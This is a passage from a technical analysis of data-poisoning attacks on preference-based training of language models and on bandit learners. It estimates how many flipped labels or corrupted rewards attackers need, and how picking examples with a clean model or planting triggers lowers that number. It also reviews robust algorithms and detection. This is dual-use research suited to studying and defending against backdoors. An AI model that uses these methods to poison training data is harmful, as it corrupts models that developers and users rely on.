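A round of n comparisons contains about 2p(1 − p)n mixed pairs, and only those are worth flipping. As p goes from ½ to nearly zero, the falls add up to ½, so the attacker faces about n / (1 − 2q) mixed pairs in all. If honest users always prefer the opposing kind, the attacker has to flip a share 1 − q of them:

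total flips ≈ n(1 − q) / (1 − 2q)

With 1,000 comparisons per round, an attacker who flips every mixed pair needs about 1,000 flips, or 1.7% of the 60,000 comparisons. An attacker who flips 55% of mixed pairs needs about 5,500, or 9.2%, because the opposing answer takes dozens of rounds to disappear. As in the attack on dueling bandits, winning by a wide margin takes fewer flips in total than winning narrowly.

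The total number of flips depends on the round size, n, not the number of rounds, provided there are enough rounds for the opposing answer to disappear. Doubling the dataset by adding rounds of the same size would therefore halve the poisoning rate.

### What keeps opposing labels coming

Real training differs from both calculations in ways that mostly make the attack harder.

Developers often retrain on all the data they have gathered, so old honest labels still count. A large clean dataset at the start has a similar effect. Zeng and colleagues assumed a small clean log when they studied fake records added before a bandit goes live. Their experiments used five clean ratings per film. To lower a film's recorded success rate from 60% to 10%, an attacker must add at least five bad ratings for every clean one. That means at least 25 fakes for a film with five clean ratings and 50,000 for one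 with 10,000. Zeng and colleagues leave large logs as an open problem, since more clean records also reduce the bandit's need to explore.

A bandit chooses among the same arms every time, whereas a language model receives new prompts. Poison that stops the model from refusing questions about weapons may not stop it from refusing questions about fraud. Raters will then continue to prefer those refusals, so the share of feedback that opposes the attack falls only as far as the poison generalises.

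Developers may also maintain exploration on purpose. In iterative DPO, the preference model often chooses from several answers to each prompt instead of two. An answer that the model being trained gives 5% of the time appears in about 10% of pairs but 34% of sets of eight. A clean preference model that rates the answer highly can pick it as the best whenever it appears. In the sixty-round illustration, if the opposing share never fell below 2%, the attacker would need about 1,030 flips instead of 500.

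Later clean labels can also undo earlier damage. In fine-tuning tests by Souly and colleagues, training on clean data after the poisoned data almost completely removed a backdoor. Extra rounds may therefore weaken an attack that poisons only the first round, even if it uses a trigger.

Some versions of iterative DPO, including the one that Zhang, Zhou and Cai describe, use human labels only to train the preference model. An attacker who can corrupt only human labels therefore has just one round in which to attack, however many rounds of training follow. The attacker can't reduce the number of labels to flip by waiting for the language model to change, but a poisoned preference model will repeat its errors in every round without any more flipped labels.

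### How few updates a bandit needs

A batched bandit algorithm commits to a block of choices and receives the rewards only when the block ends. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) presents an algorithm whose regret grows like T^(1/B) × log T, where T is the number of rounds and B is the number of batches. For 60,000 rounds, the factor T^(1/B) is about 39 with three batches, 2.7 with eleven and 1.2 with sixty. According to the paper, adding batches beyond about log T improves regret by at most a constant factor.

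A weaker guarantee needs even fewer batches. *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (2019) shows that on the order of log log T batches are enough for regret of about √(KT), the best possible when the gaps between arms can be any size. For two arms, *Batched bandit problems* (2015) gives the number as log₂ log T, rounded down, which is three for either 60,000 or a million rounds. *Optimal Batched Linear Bandits* (2024) reaches a similar result for arms that share parameters, as answers do in a reward model.

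These guarantees also help an attacker. The proof behind the oracle attack by Jun and colleagues uses only the learner's regret guarantee, so it also covers a batched bandit. If regret grows like √T, the bandit picks arms other than the attacker's target at most on the order of √T times. The share of rewards that the attacker changes still shrinks towards zero, though more slowly than with a logarithmic budget. Infrequent updates alone therefore don't force the attacker to change a large share of the rewards.

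However, the batches in these algorithms vary greatly in size. *Optimal Batched Linear Bandits* uses a few short opening batches, followed by batches of size T^(1/2), T^(3/4), T^(7/8) and so on. For 60,000 rounds, those three would contain about 245, 3,800 and 15,200 choices. The learner drops clearly bad arms early, which takes little data, and saves the long batches for arms that are hard to tell apart. By contrast, RLHF that begins with tens of thousands of existing comparisons starts with a large batch, and an attacker has to overcome the most opposing labels in that batch.

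Batched bandit algorithms often drop an arm permanently once it looks bad enough. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019) notes, citing earlier work, that a small amount of corruption can make such an algorithm eliminate the best arm. The algorithm then never collects the feedback that would correct the mistake.

### Attacks on stored feedback

Researchers have also attacked bandits that update in batches. Liu and Shroff describe a news site that collects clicks all day and updates its bandit at night. Before the update, the attacker edits the stored rewards as little as possible to make the bandit pick the target arm next.

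Liu and Shroff simulated this with five arms and 1,000 rounds of stored rewards, with the worst arm as the target. All the attacks succeeded. The edits were less than 10% of the size of the original rewards for ε-greedy, 5% for Thompson sampling (another standard algorithm) and 2% for UCB. These percentages compare the square roots of two sums of squares, so they aren't shares of altered labels.

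The attack needs few edits partly because a bandit collected the data and rarely chose the target arm. Suppose it picked the best arm 950 times and the target five times, and their average rewards differ by 0.8. The attacker can close the gap by adding 0.8 to each of the target's five rewards, whereas lowering the best arm's average by the same amount would mean editing 950 rewards. If rewards hardly vary within each arm, the five edits come to about 7% on Liu and Shroff's measure but change only 0.5% of the rewards. An attacker can't exploit such a small sample when a preference dataset already contains thousands of clean comparisons about the targeted behaviour.

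The goal is also modest, since the attacker controls only the choice made right after the update. If the site showed the target all the next day, it would collect a full day of genuine clicks, which the attacker would have to outweigh the following night. The result therefore doesn't give a budget for lasting control.

In *Data Poisoning Attacks in Contextual Bandits*, Ma, Jun and colleagues (2018) studied an attack with a narrower goal. A contextual bandit uses information about each visitor to choose an arm, and the attacker wants it to choose a certain arm for one particular kind of visitor. They found that slight changes to the stored rewards were enough. Like a backdoor, the attack aims to change behaviour only in a chosen situation.

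An attacker can also work in batches while the learner updates continuously. Zeng and colleagues limited their fake-review attacker to ten ratings per film at a time, with a wait before the next ten. UCB still picked the target film as often as it did without the limit. Each batch lowers a rival film's average enough that UCB won't return to it before the next batch arrives.

### Bandits evaluated on logged data

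Fixed data can even make a bandit easier to control if the attacker knows exactly what the data contain. *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on High-Dimensional Offline Bandits* (Hosseini, Najafi and Soleymani Baghshah, 2026) studies bandits that developers use to find the best of several image generators. Each generator is an arm. When the bandit picks one, a publicly available reward model scores the next image in that generator's log. The attacker can read the logs but can't change them, and instead slightly alters the reward model's weights before the bandit starts.

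To dictate every choice the bandit makes after its first K picks, an attacker must make the chosen arm's index exceed those of the other K − 1 arms in each round. Over T rounds, that gives (T − K)(K − 1) conditions. For a linear reward model, Hosseini and colleagues prove that a change meeting all of them almost certainly exists if the model has more weights than there are conditions. With three arms and 100 rounds, there are 194 conditions, so 195 weights are enough. Under stronger assumptions, the size of the change needed shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of weights.

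An attacker who only wants to keep the bandit away from the best arm has an easier task. One version of the attack runs through the log and adds a condition only when the bandit is about to pick that arm. In experiments, the number of conditions often grew like log T, similar to the number of edits in attacks on UCB.

Hosseini and colleagues tested the attack on two public reward models for images, using five generators and 30 prompts. For about 80% of the prompts, the attack succeeded between 90% and 100% of the time. Random changes to the weights, tested on synthetic data, had almost no effect. The attack also defeated two bandit algorithms designed to tolerate corrupted rewards. Shuffling the first half of the logged data made the attack much less successful, because the attacker had tailored the weights to a particular order of images.

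This small attack budget can't be turned into a poisoning rate. A small change to the weights can alter every score the bandit receives, so the attack may affect close to 100% of the feedback. An attacker who could only flip labels would have to produce that change through training. For a linear reward model, the number of flips needed to move the weights by a given amount generally grows in proportion to the size of the dataset.

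### Poisoning over several rounds

Wei and Zhang ran the experiment closest to poisoned iterative training, using image generators instead of language models. In each round, the generator produced 50,000 images, a reward model selected 25,000 of them, and the generator trained on the selection. The simulated users ranked the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, in a fixed order with aeroplanes first. The attacker flipped 20% of the preference pairs in every round, choosing flips that made the learned reward conflict with the users' real preferences.

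Without the attack, the average reward rose from round to round as the generator produced more aeroplanes. Under attack, the reward kept falling, and the generator ended up producing mostly the classes that users liked least. Flipping a random 20% of pairs had a weaker effect that varied widely between runs.

After one round, the average reward was 6.36 without the attack and between 5.47 and 5.65 with it, depending on how the attacker chose the flips. A generator that produced all ten classes equally often would score 5.5. The first attacked round therefore did little more than cancel the improvement clean training would have brought, and the later rounds caused most of the damage.

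Wei and Zhang also added real images to the training data. This pulled the generator back towards the original mix of classes, but not towards what users preferred.

The experiment shows that damage can build up over rounds, but not that spreading an attack over more rounds reduces the number of pairs the attacker must flip. The attacker flipped the same share of pairs in every round, even after the users' favourite images had become rare, and the researchers didn't test whether flipping a smaller share in later rounds would have worked as well. The 20% rate is also close to the 25% that Pathmanathan and colleagues needed in a single round, although the two experiments differ too much for a direct comparison.

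*Tuning without Peeking* (2025) proves a guarantee for a method of tuning language models over several rounds of user preferences. If there are s users and an attacker controls m preferences in each round, the chance of changing the final model is at most proportional to (2m + 1) / √s. To have a significant effect, the attacker must therefore control on the order of √s preferences per round. The paper concludes that more users make the attack harder, which is true of the number of preferences the attacker must control. But that number grows only tenfold when the number of users grows a hundredfold, so the required share of preferences falls to a tenth.

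A brief search found no experiment that poisons a language model over several rounds of online RLHF or iterative DPO and reports the poisoning rate in each round. It also found no controlled comparison, for any kind of model, between making a given number of flips in one round and spreading the same number over many.

We also don't know how many rounds an attacker would get with a deployed model. Hillel and colleagues write that companies update their models on user feedback "periodically", but they don't say how often or how much feedback goes into each update. By the calculations above, the amount of feedback per update would matter more to an attacker than the number of updates.

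## Does it matter that experimental attackers cannot react to the learner?

An attacker's inability to react to the learner probably matters little when the dataset is fixed. In bandit theory, an attacker who sees each choice before corrupting the feedback can need far fewer corruptions, mainly because one who must commit earlier wastes most of them on feedback the learner never receives. Poisoned comparisons in a training set aren't wasted this way. Using a clean model to choose which comparisons to poison is a separate advantage. It cut the poison needed in one DPO attack by a factor of roughly four to eight, but helped much less against reward models.

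### Selection and reaction

Researchers use "adaptive" to describe two different abilities. One is selection, in which an attacker studies the data or a similar model before training starts and picks the most useful examples to poison. The other is reaction, in which an attacker watches what the learner does and decides on each corruption in turn.

An attacker can have a model that helps it choose which data to poison without being able to react to the learner, or it can react without having such a model. Pathmanathan and colleagues gave their attacker a clean model to help with this choice, but the attacker finished before the victim's training began. The attacker that Jun and colleagues describe reacts to every choice a bandit makes, which is why a logarithmic budget is enough.

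### Why the order of moves matters

Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, study an attacker who must act before the learner draws an arm. In each round, the learner sets a probability for picking each arm. The attacker sees these probabilities, the reward every arm would give and the learner's earlier choices, and can then alter any of the rewards. The learner then draws an arm at random according to the probabilities it set.

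The corruption in a round is the largest change to any arm's reward, whether or not the learner picks that arm. The budget C is the sum of this corruption over all rounds. Erasing a click that a headline would have received if shown therefore uses as much of the budget as erasing a real click.

Suppose the news site shows its 10% headline to a random 1,000 of 100,000 visitors, and an attacker wants its recorded click rate to be 1%. An attacker who sees each choice first has to erase about 90 clicks. One who commits first must erase nine-tenths of the clicks that the headline would have received from all 100,000 visitors. That makes 9,000, of which only about 90 affect what the site records. If the learner picks an arm in n of N rounds, C corruptions lower its average by roughly:

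C / n if the attacker sees the choice first

C / N if the attacker commits first

The attacker needs to see which arm the learner pulls, but not the reward. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* proves that an attacker can succeed with a logarithmic number of changes by replacing every non-target reward with zero, without looking at it.

An attacker who moves first is at a disadvantage only if the learner's choices are hard to predict. UCB doesn't randomise, so an attacker who knows its past feedback can work out which arm it will choose next. Lykouris and colleagues point out that active arm elimination, which permanently drops arms that look clearly worse, can drop the best arm if an attacker corrupts a number of opening rounds that grows like log T. Xu and colleagues' attack took over UCB by corrupting its first rounds, also without needing to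 see the learner's choices. So against some bandits, an attacker who commits first can succeed without corrupting nearly every round.

### What robust algorithms can guarantee

Lykouris and colleagues protect the learner by running several copies of arm elimination and choosing at random which copy handles each round. A copy that handles one round in a thousand receives, on average, one in a thousand of the corruptions. It learns slowly but accurately, and when it drops an arm, the faster copies drop that arm too. The regret grows in proportion to C, multiplied by the number of arms and by roughly the regret the learner would have had without corruption.

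In *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, Gupta, Koren and Talwar replace this multiplication with an addition. Their algorithm, BARBAR, works in epochs, each up to about four times as long as the one before. It picks bad-looking arms rarely but never drops them, and it bases its estimates only on the previous epoch, so the effect of early corruption fades. Its regret is at most of order:

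K × C + (a term that grows only slightly faster than log T)

For a fixed number of arms, an attacker who moves first therefore needs a budget proportional to T to do lasting damage. But the guarantee is useful only for long runs. With ten arms, a 1% chance of failure and the constants from the proof, the first epoch lasts about 120,000 rounds, in which BARBAR picks every arm equally often. A run of 42,537 rounds, the size of the HH-RLHF harmlessness data, would end before BARBAR began to favour any arm.

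BARBAR is far weaker against an attacker who acts after seeing the learner's choice. As with the oracle attack, such an attacker needs a budget of the same order as the learner's regret on clean data, which for BARBAR grows only slightly faster than log T. The required budget therefore falls from a constant share of the rounds to a share that approaches zero as T grows.

A learner can resist reactive attackers better if it accepts more regret on clean data. When the budget is unknown, one algorithm in Wang and colleagues' *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* has regret of order √(KT) + KC², ignoring logarithms. An attacker then needs a budget of order √T, which is 1,000 for a million rounds, or 0.1%.

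*Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues, 2020) studies options that share d parameters, much as answers do in a linear reward model. Its regret bound is of order √(dT) + d^1.5 × C + C², where C is the attack budget. Because this bound also contains C², it again guarantees nothing useful once the budget reaches about √T.

Reacting to the learner helps an attacker much less if the learner knows the attack budget C in advance. The learner can then widen the error bar on each arm by C divided by the number of times it has picked that arm. Wang and colleagues show that an attacker who sees the choices can then cause only about K times as much extra regret as one who commits first. But the wider error bars make the learner explore more, even if nobody attacks.

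### Watching what the learner has learned

A reactive attacker can also track the learner's progress. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compares attackers who adjust to the learner's current estimates with attackers who follow a fixed rule for each situation and action. Both see the action before changing the reward. In simulated chains of 3 to 12 states, the number of rounds before the learner adopted the target behaviour grew linearly with the number of states for the adaptive attackers, but exponentially for the best fixed rule found. This measures how quickly an attack works, so it doesn't give a poisoning rate.

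Adaptive attackers' advantage can also depend on the learner's training. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) tests transformers trained to play bandits with poisoned rewards. In one set of tests, a transformer trained against non-adaptive attackers had a regret of about 14 against such attackers and 40 to 45 against adaptive ones. For a transformer trained against adaptive attackers, the figures were about 20 and 22.

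### An attacker who sees each comparison

Di and colleagues study a reactive attacker in a setting closer to RLHF. In each round, the learner receives a context, such as a prompt, and picks two answers to compare. The attacker sees the pair and the honest label, then decides whether to flip the label. The rewards are linear in d features, and C is the number of flips.

Their algorithm, RCDB (robust contextual dueling bandits), gives less weight to comparisons unlike any it has seen before:

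weight = min(1, α / uncertainty)

The uncertainty is high when earlier comparisons reveal little about the difference between the two answers. A flip does the most damage there, because little other evidence counteracts it. The learner sets α in inverse proportion to the number of flips it expects. Ignoring logarithms, the regret is at most of order:

d√T / κ + dC / κ

Here κ is the smallest slope of the function that turns reward differences into preference probabilities. Di and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate for all such functions.

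The learner has to guess the number of flips, C, in advance, and the guarantee fails if the attacker makes more. A guess of about √T, where T is the number of comparisons, keeps regret at the same order as on clean data. But earlier work that Di and colleagues cite shows that no algorithm can combine near-optimal regret on clean data with protection against larger budgets. For 42,537 comparisons, √T is about 206, or 0.5% of the comparisons, though the constants could change this figure a great deal.

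Di and colleagues simulated four attackers, each allowed 45 flips in 2,000 rounds (2.25%). The learner chose among 32 actions described by five features.

| Attacker | What it flips until the budget runs out |
|---|---|
| Greedy | Every label from the start |
| Random | Each label with a fixed probability |
| Adversarial | Only labels that agree with the true preference |
| Misleading | Labels in which a chosen inferior action loses |

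RCDB had lower regret than three other dueling bandit algorithms under the greedy and random attacks, and it remained robust under the adversarial and misleading attacks. The adversarial attack generally caused much higher regret. CoLSTIM, the best of the other three algorithms under the greedy and random attacks, was the most vulnerable to the misleading attack.

The proof can't explain RCDB's success at this scale. With the simulation's settings and a 1% chance of failure, the explicit upper bound on regret is about three million, but regret over 2,000 rounds can't exceed 16,000.

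The adversarial attack does more harm than the greedy one because it flips only correct labels. Suppose 80% of honest labels agree with the true preference. The greedy attack flips the first 45 labels, which makes 36 of them wrong but corrects the other nine. The adversarial attack leaves mistaken labels alone, so it can spread 45 flips over about 56 rounds and make all 56 labels wrong.

This advantage comes from knowing people's true preferences, and someone editing a fixed dataset could use that knowledge too. The simulations also gave every attacker the same number of flips and compared the resulting regret, so they show that better-informed flips can do more harm, but not how many fewer flips a reactive attacker would need.

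### What a fixed dataset leaves to react to

People who poison preference data can see what they are corrupting before they act, unlike a bandit attacker who moves first. A dishonest annotator reads both answers before choosing a label, and someone who edits a finished dataset can read every pair and every honest label. All the poisoned comparisons go into training, whereas about 8,910 of the 9,000 erased clicks in the news-site example have no effect. Even if developers train on only a random tenth of the dataset, they discard clean and poisoned comparisons in about equal proportion, so the poisoning rate stays about the same.

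These attackers can't watch the model learn. If they could, they might stop poisoning as soon as the attack worked. But researchers already get most of this benefit by trying several poisoning rates and reporting the lowest successful one. The PPO attack by Rando and Tramèr failed at 4% and worked at 5%, so stopping at the ideal moment could have cut at most about 425 of the 2,130 poisoned comparisons.

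A reactive attacker could also aim later poison at what the model hasn't yet learned, such as topics it still refuses. This might further reduce the amount of poison needed, but none of the language-model experiments described so far let an attacker adjust the poison during training. Rando and Tramèr note that they couldn't tailor prompts to the model under attack because they reused prompts and answers that other researchers had collected. They suggest that the attack might behave differently if developers collected comparisons during training. Hillel and colleagues' simulated users chose their own prompts and rated the model's own answers, but that alone doesn't test whether changing tactics during training helps.

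With several rounds of labelling, an untriggered attack could need far fewer flips, as in the example with 60,000 comparisons. But the attacker hardly needs to react to the learner to achieve this. An annotator could decide in advance to flip half of the labels that favour a refusal, and would then make fewer flips as the model refused less often.

### Choosing examples with a clean model

Pathmanathan and colleagues tested selection directly. They first trained a DPO model on clean data, then scored every comparison by how strongly this model favoured the honest winner, using the quantity inside the DPO loss. They added a trigger to the highest-scoring comparisons and flipped their labels. The table shows GPT-4's average harmfulness ratings for Llama 2 7B, on a scale of 1 to 5, after two and five passes through the data.

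| Poisoning rate | Random, two passes | Chosen, two passes | Random, five passes | Chosen, five passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.99 | 1.79 | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 1.99 | 2.09 | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 1.98 | 2.50 | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 2.45 | 4.18 | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 3.98 | 2.93 | 4.32 |

After five passes, 0.5% chosen poison matched 4% random poison, an eightfold reduction in the amount needed. The close match is partly luck, because the rating for random poison was lower at 5% than at 4%. After only two passes, 0.5% chosen poison had almost no effect. Pathmanathan and colleagues also scored the answers with a clean reward model. By that measure, it took 1% chosen poison to match 4% random poison after five passes, a fourfold reduction.

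Part of the reduction in poison may come from avoiding ambiguous comparisons. A clean reward model's rankings differ from about 27% of the labels in this dataset's test set. If those labels are mistaken, 100 random flips include about 73 that teach the model to be harmful and 27 that teach the opposite, a net effect of 46. Flipping only clear cases could bring the net effect close to 100. That would only roughly halve the poison needed, so the chosen examples must also have taught the model more per flip.

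More elaborate selection didn't help. On Mistral 7B, Pathmanathan and colleagues started from the 5% of comparisons with the highest scores and used training gradients to narrow them to 1%. Measured on the clean reward model's scale, the attack's effect after five passes was 2.82, compared with 4.57 when they took the top 1% by score. Spreading the poisoned comparisons across different subjects made little difference.

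The attacker also needs a suitable clean model. The comparisons chosen for Llama 2 barely overlapped with those for Mistral 7B or Gemma 7B. The top 0.5% for Mistral and Gemma had 22% in common, or about 47 of 212 comparisons, whereas two random sets of that size would share about one. Pathmanathan and colleagues didn't poison one model with examples chosen for another, so those examples might have worked too.

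Chosen poison can be easier to detect than random poison. Pathmanathan and colleagues took a dataset with 5% poison and removed the 10% of comparisons with the lowest loss. This caught about 60% of the chosen poison but missed most of the random poison.

Choosing which conversations to poison helped much less consistently against reward models. The table compares Rando and Tramèr's results for poisoning the conversations with the largest gap in harmfulness, randomly chosen conversations, and conversations about one topic. Each figure is the 7B reward model's accuracy on triggered prompts, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

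| Poisoning rate | Random | Largest gap | One topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 42.5% | 49.1% | 54.4% |
| 1% | 42.3% | 43.7% | 36.3% |
| 3% | 38.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |
| 4% | 30.4% | 29.1% | 28.2% |
| 5% | 28.2% | 28.1% | 29.2% |

Choosing the largest gaps clearly helped only at a poisoning rate of 3%. It may have done poorly at 0.5% because 212 extreme conversations were too unlike the ordinary ones in the test set.

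An attacker with a narrow goal may need to know only the data. Wu and colleagues compared methods that use the reward model's gradients with simpler ones that flip the comparisons most similar to the target answer. The simpler methods were often as good and sometimes much better, although the best method varied by dataset.

Selection could therefore explain much of the difference between 4% and 0.5% in DPO experiments on a dataset of this size, but little of the 5% threshold for PPO. For untriggered attacks, selection reduced the rate only from 50% to 25%. Selection also can't explain why a bandit attacker's share shrinks as the number of rounds grows. If an attack needs a fixed share of the data, cutting that share by a factor of eight makes it smaller but still fixed, and Pathmanathan and colleagues tested selection at only one dataset size.
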